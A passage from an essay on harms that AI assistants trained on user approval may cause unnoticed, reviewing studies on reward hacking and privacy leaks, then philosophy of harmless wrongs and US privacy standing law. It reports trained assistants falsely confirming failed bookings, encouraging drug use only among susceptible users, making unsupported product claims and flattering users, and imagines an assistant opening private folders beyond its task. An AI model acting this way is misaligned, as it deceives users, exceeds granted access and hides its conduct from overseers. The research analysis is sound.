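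The result is only partly reassuring, though. The preference model was supposed to reward honesty and harmlessness, yet it did not reduce these answers. The judge sometimes classified nearly identical answers differently, which could hide a real effect in either direction. And best-of-32 only chooses among answers the assistant already writes, whereas a long training run can make rare answers common.

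The test also covers only harms that a third party can find in the text of an answer. Opus could detect that an answer told someone to leave her husband. But if the assistant had opened a folder of letters while looking up a train time, as in case A, Opus could not have detected that from the answer.

Disempowering conversations became more common among rated conversations during the study, as one might expect if training on approval had made Claude worse. They increased sharply around June 2025, roughly when new models were released, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the models. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about ordinary mistakes may also have shrunk as a share of the feedback as the models made fewer of them.

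### Preferring the draft that leaks

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, ran an experiment that is much like case B, in which an assistant tells a hiring manager about a woman's breakdown. They gave each of 300 American adults one of six situations, along with invented notes, calendar entries or messages. In one situation, the participant had to post a personal update to colleagues. In another, a friend wanted help with a job opportunity, and the participant's messages contained another candidate's traumatic history.

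Participants wrote their own message, then read one by an AI agent and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers had not mentioned privacy up to that point. They had picked situations in which the agent's message revealed every sensitive item on a list drawn up in advance, so the experiment measures how well people spot leaks, not how often agents leak.

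Nearly half of participants (48.0%) preferred the agent's message or called both good. They often cited the useful detail in the agent's message as their reason, some of which was the leaked information.

To decide which disclosures were harmful, Zhang and colleagues went back to the participants. For each sensitive item in the agent's message, they told the participant what kind of information it was, who would receive it and whose privacy it affected, then asked how harmful it would be to disclose. An item counted as harmful for a participant if she rated it at least "somewhat harmful". They used these informed ratings as the ground truth for judging both messages.

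Suppose a participant's message contains one of four items she later rates as harmful, and the agent's message contains all four. Her message has a leakage rate of 25%, and the agent's has a rate of 100%. If she rates none of the items as harmful, both rates are zero. Averaged over all participants, the leakage rate was 15.7% for their own messages. For the messages they chose, it was 38.4% if "both are good" counts as keeping their own message and 55.0% if it counts as accepting the agent's. The higher figure better fits an agent that sends its message unless the user objects, and the lower one better fits a user who has already written her own.

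The advantage of this standard is that it judges a person's choice by her own view of privacy when she knows what is at stake, rather than by anyone else's. Its weakness is that asking about harm can itself suggest harm. People had already chosen the agent's message before they were asked, so the question can't explain their choice, but it could exaggerate the increase in leakage. Each additional item that a participant calls harmful counts against the agent's message, which contains all of them, but may not count against her own.

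Zhang and colleagues then grouped participants by what they chose, why, and what they thought once they knew about the leak. Four people didn't fit any group.

| Share of participants | Message they favored | Saw harm once informed | Typical reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.3% | Their own | Yes | Privacy |
| 12.7% | Their own | Yes | It sounded more like them |
| 7.3% | Their own | No | It sounded more like them |
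| 21.3% | The agent's, or both | Yes | The agent's was more useful |
| 19.3% | The agent's, or both | No | The agent's was more useful |
| 9.7% | Mixed | Yes, but their own message leaked as much | Mostly unrelated to privacy |

The blind spot is clearest in the 21.3% of participants who favored a useful message and saw the harm only later. They had been careful in their own messages, which leaked 9.6% of what they considered harmful, but they then accepted a message that leaked all of it.

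Participants who rejected the agent's message because it didn't sound like them also pose a problem for training. Their choice was right for privacy, but a preference model trained on it might learn to favor a more personal tone. The next version of the agent could then leak the same secret in that tone. Fewer than three in ten participants rejected the message because it revealed the secret.

The 19.3% who liked the agent's message and saw no harm even when informed had, by their own standard, nothing to correct through feedback. But some of the secrets belonged to other people, and participants tended to consider it less harmful to disclose a patient's recovery or a company's plans on social media than to disclose their own money troubles. Informed ratings can therefore show what users would object to, but may understate the objections of other people, such as a patient or a rival candidate.

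The agents in the experiment ran on models from roughly 2022 to 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model, Llama 70B and Zephyr, all now several generations old. Newer models may leak less, but this matters little because the finding is about human attention, and better writing may even make a leak easier to miss. The participants were also handling invented secrets. They might take more care with their own, although in daily life they would not usually write a whole message first and compare it with the agent's.

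### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Neither the ratings of Claude nor the privacy experiment involved training an assistant on people's approval. The claim that such training would produce more harmful outputs is therefore an inference. To test it, researchers would need to train a model this way and compare it with the version they started from.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with real evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two preference models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two easiest tests, because their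 evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct judgments. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved of outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often after the model was trained, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right.

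| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, preference model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained model's wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

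These figures are weaker evidence than they first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that neither preference model received the passage that a question was about. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only the start of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer.

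Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with the general preference model and first reproduced the original result, in which the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model that could fit the whole passage, gave the passage to the preference model as well, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage from the preference model again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose.

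Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that withholding the passage simulates evaluators who don't have time to check a long source. They stand by their claim that the misleading behavior was unintended.

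The critique shows that an ordinary training run with enough information can make a model more accurate instead of more misleading, so the original figures are weak evidence about RLHF in general. They are still relevant to unnoticed harms, because a preference model that never sees the passage is in the same position as a user who never sees which folders her assistant opened. In her case, the missing information isn't a coding mistake that someone could fix before training.

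The critics' own results are also a reason for caution about that comparison. With the newer model, missing information prevented learning but didn't make the answers less accurate, so an evaluator that lacks information doesn't always produce a worse assistant. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that the software cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result.

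### Claims a customer cannot check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. The paper studies a simulated shop where the customer sees only prices and the assistant has a list of each product's features. The customer asks for a feature, and the researchers control whether the list shows that the cheapest product has it, shows that the product lacks it, or leaves this unclear.

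They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. When the list didn't mention the feature, the share of answers claiming the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the list marked the feature as absent, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Another small model, Llama-2-7b, changed similarly. After training, more than 80% of answers received the highest satisfaction rating.

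In one example, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen, but the list gives the screen type for only one of three models. Before training, the assistant tells the customer that the other two screen types aren't listed. After training, it says those two models could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colors, without mentioning that it doesn't know their screen types. The customer has no reason to rate this answer poorly until the television arrives, so some researchers collect ratings after the outcome is known.

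Liang and colleagues also asked the assistant multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate what it "believed". They concluded that training had mainly weakened the connection between these estimates and the assistant's claims, rather than simply confusing it about the products. After training, true but misleading statements were more common and were associated with worse purchases than before, in a statistical model that accounted for other kinds of misleading language.

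This is the clearest demonstration that rewarding satisfaction can increase claims that customers cannot check. The effect is less certain in other advice and sales conversations, where the same training raised the rates of four kinds of misleading language by only about 8 to 10 percentage points. An AI model did most of the judging in these tests, and people asked to identify misleading language often disagreed with one another.

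In a separate test relevant to hidden commercial steering, Liang and colleagues told several assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own corporate interests. Unsupported claims rose by about 26 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The increase came from instructions, not from training on approval, so it shows what a company could cause by writing a prompt. The test also measured only what the assistants said. In case C, an assistant could drop a vacancy to make room for a paid one without saying anything false, and a test of misleading language would not catch it.

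### Deceiving some users and not others

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant on the ratings, then ran another round.

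In one setting, a simulated user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant told them about the error. Over several rounds, it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if nothing had happened. Because users couldn't see that the booking had failed, they approved of the false confirmation, and their approval reinforced it.

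Other settings involved harms that users could see but didn't recognize or didn't mind. In one, users told the assistant about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users likely to reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the assistant. The trained assistant encouraged the behavior in this group and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It did the same when the descriptions didn't reveal who was gullible, as long as the groups differed in some other recognizable way.

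This happens because the assistant can respond to what it knows about each user. When it can tell the groups apart, it can encourage drug use only among the susceptible 2% and gain their approval without losing that of the other 98%. This harm barely shows up in average scores. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the assistant trained with 2% susceptible users looked no different from the original.

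Before each round of training, Williams and colleagues removed conversations that another AI model judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely reporting successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, a harm that was harder for the judging model to detect.

These experiments used simulated users, not real people, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because their results require only a small minority of users to give ratings like the simulated ones. They also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support. Carroll, an author of the original experiments, also co-wrote a critique that has since weakened that support. The critique still accepts that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products, but treats this as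 separate from training on paid evaluators' judgments.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case in a real product. It involved flattery, or sycophancy, which users can see but may enjoy too much to penalize. OpenAI reported that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. It also said the new signal from users' ratings was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

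That is a reasonable defense of the thumbs-down, but it doesn't show that a thumbs-up means nothing went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI described the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The checks before release relied on similar impressions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". But in A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, users rated the new version well, and OpenAI released it.

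The episode shows that good ratings can accompany a change that a company soon regrets. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the change, because OpenAI had altered several things at once. Afterwards OpenAI promised to revise its training methods and the model's standing instructions, and to add safeguards for honesty.

The ratings had not revealed the flattery, but users could see it on their screens, and their public complaints exposed the problem. If the assistant had instead started opening more private folders than it needed, users would not have seen it and so would not have complained.

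## Whether an act nobody notices can harm or wrong anyone

Some philosophers would say that if an assistant opens a folder of private letters and nobody ever finds out, it has neither harmed nor wronged anyone. In case A, a woman approves of a correct train time without knowing that the assistant also opened letters from her therapist. If these philosophers are right, her approval is accurate, and a system that learns from it has missed nothing. The mathematics of partial observability does not settle whether they are right.

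### The case that unfelt acts are harmless

Gerald Foos, who owned a motel near Denver, said he had secretly watched his guests for decades, and the journalist Gay Talese wrote a book about him, *The Voyeur's Motel*. A reviewer for the public radio station WAMC strongly disagreed with Foos's insistence that he had harmed none of the guests because none knew he was watching (*Gay Talese Stays Too Long at the Voyeur's Motel*, 2016).

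A better defense of this position than Foos's begins with hedonism, the view that only the pleasures and pains in a life make it go well or badly. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble, 2016) argues that the best reason to be a hedonist is the *experience requirement*, which holds that something can benefit or harm a being only if it changes what her experiences are like. This seems obvious to Bramble and many others, because an event that never affects your experience doesn't seem to affect you at all.

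Bramble has an argument for people who don't find it obvious that nothing can harm a person without affecting her experiences. If something could harm her that way, it could also harm her after she died, but Bramble holds that nothing can benefit or harm us after we die. Bramble's support for this is the example of artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who suffered a great deal and knew that almost nobody appreciated their work. Both became hugely famous after they died, as they had wanted, yet we still think of their lives as unfortunate. If fame after death could benefit anyone, that much fame should have changed our minds.

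Bramble admits that this argument isn't decisive. Perhaps van Gogh did gain from his later fame, but only a little, although Bramble can't think of a principled reason why such gains should always be small. An opponent could also argue that hidden betrayals are bad because they can spoil a person's decisions even if she never suffers for it, as when she goes on confiding in a friend who repeats everything. Hidden betrayals could then harm the living without harming the dead, who no longer make decisions, and Bramble's argument would fail.

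Even if the experience requirement is true, some events harm people who never notice them. For Bramble, an event harms someone if her life as a whole goes worse in some respect than it would have gone without that event. She needn't know about the event or about the life she missed. In case C, an assistant leaves a suitable vacancy off a woman's shortlist. If she would have enjoyed that job more than the one she ends up with, the omission harmed her, even though she felt content when she read the list.

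People can also be wrong about what they are feeling. Bramble quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of a refrigerator that whines. Its owner stops noticing the noise. He realizes only when the compressor cuts out that he has a headache and that the noise had been making his day unpleasant. An assistant that interrupts its user all day might have the same effect on her, even while she rates each interruption as useful. A hedonist therefore can't treat a thumbs-up as a reliable sign of how someone feels, let alone of how her life is going.

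The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give a person any experience she wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. None of it would be real, and she wouldn't remember plugging in. Most of us doubt that this would be the best life for her, which suggests that something besides experience matters. Many philosophers think the example refutes hedonism, but Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, warns that its implications are more complicated than people usually realize.

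Bramble agrees that plugging into the machine wouldn't be best, but thinks a hedonist can explain why. The machine might be unable to produce the deepest pleasures of love, because in real life those depend on actually being loved. Someone who doesn't love you will get small things wrong, such as being too impatient or too patient with you, or missing a chance to comfort you, and you may not notice for years.

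This reply also covers many secret betrayals, since a friend who despises you is likely to be worse company. But in case A, the assistant gives the same answer about the train whether or not it has opened the letters, so by Bramble's standard the woman is no worse off.

The claim that the assistant also did nothing wrong goes further. In *Privacy and Perfect Voyeurism*, Doyle (2009) defends a claim like this about human watchers, arguing that there is nothing wrong with "perfect voyeurism", which is covert watching or listening that nobody discovers or publicizes. The philosophers Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor had each tried to show that it is wrong. Doyle argues that all three fail, but grants that the intuition on their side is stubborn.

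Real voyeurism can do grave harm if someone detects or publicizes it, and Doyle thinks it deserves severe punishment to the extent that it does. Foos would not qualify as a perfect voyeur, because he kept a journal and, as WAMC reports, the publisher was to pay him to use it. Hedonism alone does not lead to Doyle's conclusion. Bramble's paper is about what makes a life go well, and someone could accept all of it and still think that some harmless acts are wrong.

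### What a discovery reveals

Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) rejects the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Nagel considers a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. If the saying is true, none of this is a misfortune for the man so long as he never suffers from it. Nagel thinks betrayal is bad whether or not the victim discovers it, and that this is why discovering it makes us unhappy. In a post about motel voyeurism on the blog *What's Wrong?*, Boonin (2017) also rejects the saying, and with it the idea that undetected voyeurism is a harmless vice.

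Nagel is surely right that the distress is about something that happened earlier. Anyone who had just learned that her friends had betrayed her would be baffled to hear that nothing bad had happened until she found out. But his argument may not show that the betrayal harmed her before then. Her friends could have wronged her without making her life go worse. A hedonist can agree that they wronged her and still say that the harm began when she found out.

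In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg defines harm, without reference to experience, as a setback to a person's interests. For the purposes of criminal law, he adds that the setback must violate her rights. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, gives the example of a trespass that a landowner never notices. The trespass sets back the owner's interest in the land even if it leaves his prospects in life unchanged.

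The difficulty is deciding which interests people have. In *Balancing Privacy and Free Speech*, Tunick (2015) works from Feinberg's definition and imagines that someone secretly films him in an embarrassing situation and posts the video publicly, with nothing to identify him, but nobody ever watches it. Tunick concludes that he seems to have suffered no setback to his interests. But if a landowner has an interest in deciding who walks on his land, Tunick might equally have an interest in deciding who films him, and the secret filming would set back that interest even if nobody watched the video.

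Case A has the same ambiguity. If the woman's interest is that no other person should learn what the letters say, nothing has set it back. But if she has an interest in deciding who or what may open them, the assistant set that interest back when it opened the folder.

Tunick doesn't accept the principle of "no harm, no foul" either. Someone might always find the video later, so he gives another example that removes that possibility. In it, police can point a device at people from a distance, and it reveals only whether they are carrying an illegal substance. An innocent person may never know that the police searched her, and they learn nothing private about her. Tunick still thinks the device takes something of value from anyone the police use it on.

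This is closer to case A than the motel is, because no human read the letters. Tunick considers trust as one explanation. A government that searches people without grounds for suspicion shows that it doesn't trust them, and they may stop trusting it. This is a persuasive argument against a policy of secret searches, which people are likely to hear about eventually, but it is weaker against a single search that stays secret.

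In "Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons" (1971), Benn argues that secretly watching a person deceives her about her situation. She decides how to behave on the assumption that she is alone, and the watcher has made that assumption false for reasons that can't be hers. The watcher has failed to respect her as someone who makes her own choices, even if she never finds out or suffers for it.

A sceptic can reply that we act on false beliefs about our situation all the time. Friends who plan a surprise party deceive the guest of honor, and few people would say they wrong her. So Benn needs to say which facts other people may not hide from us. Whether someone is watching us in a bedroom is a good candidate, since people behave differently there when they think they are being watched.

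Case A is less obvious, because the letters already existed and the woman did nothing that day on the assumption that they would stay closed. But she had earlier given the assistant access to her files, presumably on the understanding that it would open only what a task required. If it opens other files too, she based her decision to give access on a false belief. I think this is the best basis for applying Benn's argument to case A, and it makes the wrong depend on what she understood when she gave access, not on what the letters contain.

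Even people who condemn voyeurism disagree about how bad it is. *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) lists deceit, harmful consequences and the violation of religious, legal and conventional norms among voyeurism's troubling features, but still calls it something of a "moral misdemeanor".

### Wrongs that don't depend on harm

Solomon (2010) answered a question on a philosophy website about a peeping Tom who claimed that he wasn't hurting anyone. Solomon replied that the man's behavior may be wrong even if it hurts no one, because it may violate his roommate's privacy. By this reasoning, Foos's claim that the guests weren't hurt is separate from his claim that he did nothing seriously wrong, though he treated them as one.

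*Harmless Rapes?* (Spena 2010) quotes at length Arthur Ripstein's example of a harmless wrong. While you are out, Ripstein lets himself into your home with tools that don't damage the lock, and he naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, a hairnet and lint-free pajamas, and he leaves everything clean. He does you no harm in any ordinary sense, but he has no right to be there.

The assistant in case A didn't break in, because the woman gave it access. A closer comparison would be a cleaner who has a key and naps in the owner's bed. The owner gave the cleaner the key to come in and clean, so the nap goes beyond what the owner agreed to. Similarly, permission to search someone's files for a ticket need not be permission to open her therapist's letters.

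Gardner and Shute (2000), in *The Wrongness of Rape*, make the argument with a far graver act. They describe the rape of an unconscious woman who is not injured and never learns of it. The rapist tells nobody and dies in an unrelated accident as he leaves the house. Gardner and Shute define harm as a worsening of someone's prospects, so by their definition this rape harms nobody, but they hold that it is still wrong. They treat it as the central case of rape because it contains the wrong without the injuries and trauma that usually accompany it.

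Gardner and Shute support this intuition with an argument. Victims who know what happened to them are usually distressed, and their distress is reasonable, so something about the act must justify it. The distress can't justify itself, since the victim would then have had nothing to be distressed about. So the act must be wrong before anyone reacts to it. Gardner and Shute think that anyone who denies this has to regard the victims' reactions as irrational. They also refuse to say that the unconscious woman is harmed simply by having been violated, because that sounds to them like the old idea of the "fallen woman".

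This argument has much the same form as Nagel's, but it concludes that the act was a wrong rather than a harm, so a hedonist can accept it. It is hard to reject when the act would reasonably upset the person affected. Suppose the woman in case A would reasonably be upset to learn that the assistant had opened her letters. Then she already had something to be upset about when she pressed thumbs-up. To reject this, Doyle's followers would have to say that her distress was unreasonable, or that it was only about the risk that someone had read the letters or passed them on.

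The argument doesn't settle how serious an unnoticed wrong is. Gardner (2017), in *Reasonable Reactions to the Wrongness of Rape*, addresses this by comparing rape to breaking a promise. We can rely on a promise because it binds the person who made it, so our reliance can't be what makes it binding. But our reliance is often what makes breaking it serious. If everyone has forgotten a promise, breaking it doesn't matter much. Rape might have turned out to be similar, only slightly wrong in itself and serious mostly because of the trauma. Gardner thinks readers' outrage at the imaginary case shows otherwise, since nobody is as outraged by a lie or a theft that has no consequences.

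Outrage is an imperfect test, though, because readers may be responding to what such acts normally do to people. Rape is usually devastating, and breaking a forgotten promise usually isn't. A sceptic could explain the intuition about voyeurs in the same way. But Gardner's comparison shows that someone who believes in harmless wrongs can think some are worse than others. Opening the letters could be about as serious as breaking a forgotten promise, or considerably worse because letters from a therapist are so private.

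### Mill's harm principle and the unnoticed trespass

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill held that society may use its power against a person only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle seems to imply that the law can't forbid a harmless wrong. Yet almost everyone thinks the law should forbid secretly napping in a stranger's bed, as in Ripstein's example, and certainly a rape that nobody discovers.

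Gardner and Shute answer that the harm principle allows the law to forbid a harmless act if failing to forbid it would be harmful. As Spena quotes them, they reason that if the law permitted rapes like the one they describe, people's rights to sexual autonomy would be violated more often. That would harm victims who became aware of the violation, and also a much larger group, mainly women, who would have more reason to be afraid. A law against rape reduces these harms, which is enough to satisfy the harm principle.

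Ripstein rejects this argument because it gives the wrong reason for the law. Spena and Edwards both report that he thinks it explains neither why his napping in your bed wrongs you nor what justifies making it a crime. The nap isn't like a small discharge of pollution, which matters because many of them together poison a river. He also thinks it unfair to forbid people to do something that interferes with nobody merely because the ban makes some other crime less likely.

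In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein proposes replacing Mill's harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", under which the law may restrict conduct only to secure people's independence from one another. You have the right to decide who uses your home. Someone who naps there without your permission takes that decision away from you, even if you never notice.

Spena supports part of this. Rapes that cause no felt harm cause none in total, however many there are. Permitting them could lead to harm only by making other, harmful rapes more common, and Spena points out that Gardner and Shute offer no data to show this. Spena instead refines the idea of harm so that no rape counts as harmless. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, whom Edwards discusses, sees a danger in this kind of move, because the harm principle no longer rules anything out if we adjust the definition of harm whenever we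 want to forbid something.

Edwards gives the fullest reply in defence of the principle, comparing a society that forbids all trespass with an otherwise identical one that forbids only harmful trespass. In the second, some people would enter houses they thought were empty and find the owner at home. Some owners would spend more on security, and others who couldn't afford it would enjoy their homes less. Banning harmless trespass would therefore probably prevent harm. This is a plausible guess about how people would behave, but Edwards has no more data than Gardner and Shute.

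Edwards also thinks Ripstein expects too much of the harm principle, which was never meant to explain why trespass is wrong. The version Edwards defends only adds the condition that the state may not make something a crime unless doing so would probably prevent harm. Lawmakers can accept that condition and still forbid the nap because it wrongs the owner. They also don't treat the napper as a mere tool for preventing other people's crimes, as long as they punish only wrongdoers who deserve it. I find this convincing as a defense of the principle, but Edwards concedes Ripstein's main point that the napper wrongs the owner whatever the effects.

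Requiring that the act be wrong also keeps the principle from permitting too much. Edwards takes an example from the philosopher Hamish Stewart. If the thought of other people drinking carrot juice traumatized enough of the population, a ban on carrot juice would prevent harm, but nobody does wrong by drinking it. Developers face a similar problem. Some users might be upset to learn that an assistant had read any of their email, including the message with the train ticket. Their distress would be real, but it wouldn't show that the assistant should have left that message alone.

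Developers don't have to satisfy the harm principle before they train an assistant to leave a private folder closed. Edwards sketches one argument for the principle, which is that criminal law is a clumsy tool. It can take away people's liberty, careers and sometimes families, so the state needs a strong reason to use it. Training an assistant punishes nobody, and the main drawback here is that the assistant may sometimes fail to find things. Someone who would never make case A a crime could still think it well worth training against.

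### Where the disagreement lies

Whether an unnoticed act can harm someone depends partly on whether welfare requires experience. Neither side has a proof, because an opponent can answer Bramble's argument about the dead in several ways, and a hedonist can accept Nagel's argument about betrayal. The answer affects fewer cases than one might expect, because most unnoticed harms eventually affect what the victim experiences. What we compare the victim's life with often matters more.

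Edwards illustrates this with a doctor who gives a patient a drug that prolongs her fever. The patient is no worse off than she was a moment before, but she is worse off than she would have been without the drug. In case C, the woman is no worse off after reading her shortlist than she was the night before, but she is worse off than she would have been if the list had included the missing job. A developer who checked for harm by asking whether users' lives had got worse would miss this harm.

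The answer also depends on whether an act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. Gardner and Shute's argument from reasonable distress seems to me the best evidence that it can. A sceptic has to explain why it is reasonable for people to be upset when they learn of an intrusion that left them no worse off and now carries no risk. Someone could believe that rights work this way and still doubt that an assistant with access to the folder violated anyone's rights in case A.

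People also disagree about whether to judge an act on its own or as part of a practice that others are likely to discover. Doyle's conclusion is about watching that is never discovered, and nobody can be sure beforehand that it won't be. Training also shapes an assistant's tendencies rather than single acts, and those tendencies show up in millions of conversations. Suppose an assistant opens private folders unnecessarily ten million times a day, and each time there is a one-in-a-million chance that the user finds out. Then about ten users will find out every day, and a single news story could alarm the rest.

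Spena's point that harmless acts add up to no harm doesn't justify this practice. The point is true of intrusions that nobody discovers, but a developer can't know in advance which ones those will be.

### What training should aim at in the three cases

Each of these views gives training a different target.

| View | Case A: letters opened | Case B: breakdown revealed | Case C: vacancy left out |
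|---|---|---|---|
| Only experience matters; judge the single act | Nothing | The lost interview and what followed from it | The better working life she would have had |
| Only experience matters; judge the practice | The distress and leaks that such searches will sometimes cause | All losses that such disclosures tend to cause | All losses that such omissions tend to cause |
| Interests can suffer unnoticed | Her interest in deciding who or what opens the letters | Her interest in keeping the secret, and the lost interview | Her interest in finding suitable work |
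| Rights bind apart from welfare | Opening what the task didn't require | Revealing the secret, whatever the manager did next | Any breach of what the assistant undertook to do for her |

In case A, a sceptic who judges the single act would leave the woman's thumbs-up as it is, while one who judges the practice would subtract something for the risk of discovery. That deduction can determine which search the assistant should use. Suppose, as before, that a thorough search opens every folder, while a restrained one stays out of private folders and misses the ticket one time in fifty. If she loses 2 points when the ticket is missed, the thorough search saves her an average of 0.04 points per request. Suppose also that she would lose 50 points in distress if she discovered the intrusion. If she finds out one time in a thousand, her average loss from the thorough search is 0.05 points, so the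 assistant should use the restrained one. If she finds out one time in ten thousand, the average loss is only 0.005 points, and the thorough search is better.

A developer who penalized only the expected distress would be rewarding concealment, because the assistant could reduce that distress either by leaving the folder closed or by making its searches harder to discover. A penalty for opening the folder would avoid this problem, because it would stay the same however well the assistant hid what it did. Someone would still have to decide how large that penalty should be.

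In case B, even the strictest sceptic would see a harm to correct, because the remark about the woman's breakdown lost her the interview, and she feels that loss. If the manager had ignored the remark and interviewed her anyway, the sceptic would see no harm, but someone who believes in rights would see the same wrong. Both would train the assistant in nearly the same way, because it can't predict how a manager will react and the safe course is to leave the breakdown out.

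For training, it is enough that she would probably have had the interview if the assistant had kept quiet. It may seem that the manager, not the assistant, caused her to lose it, and that matters for deciding whom to blame. Tunick raises a similar doubt about someone who spies on an adulterer and spreads the news. If the adulterer's wife leaves him, the spy may not be the morally relevant cause.

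The sceptic, who sees nothing to correct in case A, must count the missing vacancy in case C as a full harm if the woman would have been happier in that job. Someone who cares only about rights has more trouble objecting, because people don't ordinarily have a right to hear about every job that would suit them. The assistant betrayed the woman's trust if it dropped the vacancy to make room for an advertiser, since she had asked for suitable work, but it may have wronged nobody if it searched honestly and missed the vacancy. After an honest search, a developer who trained only against violations of rights could leave the omission alone, but one who trained for users' welfare would have to correct it.

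## How courts treat privacy intrusions the victim never noticed

Judges face the philosophers' dispute when someone sues over an intrusion she didn't notice at the time. A victim can sue only after the intrusion is discovered or at least suspected, so intrusions that stay secret never reach court. The judge must decide whether the intrusion itself injured her, and courts in the United States and Europe have given different answers.

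### What a US federal court counts as an injury

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court developed standing, the rule on who may bring a lawsuit, from those words. *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (Rakoff, 2025), a ruling on website tracking, lists three requirements for standing. The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a decision in the plaintiff's favor must be likely to remedy it.

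Physical injury and lost money are clearly concrete injuries. An intangible injury, such as a damaged reputation, counts as concrete only if it closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally let people sue over. Congress can create a new right and allow people to sue when someone violates it, but under the Supreme Court's recent decisions the violation alone isn't a concrete injury. If the plaintiff lacks standing, the court dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law.

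### A false label in a credit file

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, and the dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three major US credit-reporting companies. The report wrongly suggested that he was on a Treasury Department list of terrorists and drug traffickers. According to Courthouse News, the dealer asked Ramirez's wife to buy the car instead. TransUnion charged businesses extra for such alerts. Schwartz explains in *Privacy Standing* (2024) that the company looked for matches using only first and last names. It ignored birth dates, middle initials and Social Security numbers, so it flagged many people who shared a name with someone on the list.

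Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people TransUnion had flagged, including himself. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit reporting companies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate, and a jury found that TransUnion had not. *Standing and Privacy Harms* (Solove and Citron, 2021) reports that the jury awarded each person $984.22 in damages that the Act allows without proof of loss, plus $6,353.08 to punish the company. An appeals court reduced the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million.

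In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of these people had no standing to sue over the false alerts. Between January and July 2011, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders and other businesses. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared this to defamation and accepted that it was a concrete injury. The company had not sent out reports on the other 6,332 during those months. Kavanaugh likened their files to an insulting letter that someone writes and then leaves in a desk drawer, where it harms nobody.

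The 6,332 people also argued that TransUnion had put them at risk, since it might have sent their reports to a lender at any time. According to the law firm Goodwin (2021), the majority replied with the example of a woman who shares the road with a reckless driver and gets home safely. She was in danger, but the danger alone did not injure her. A past risk supports a claim for damages only if the feared event happened or the risk caused a separate harm, such as anxiety.

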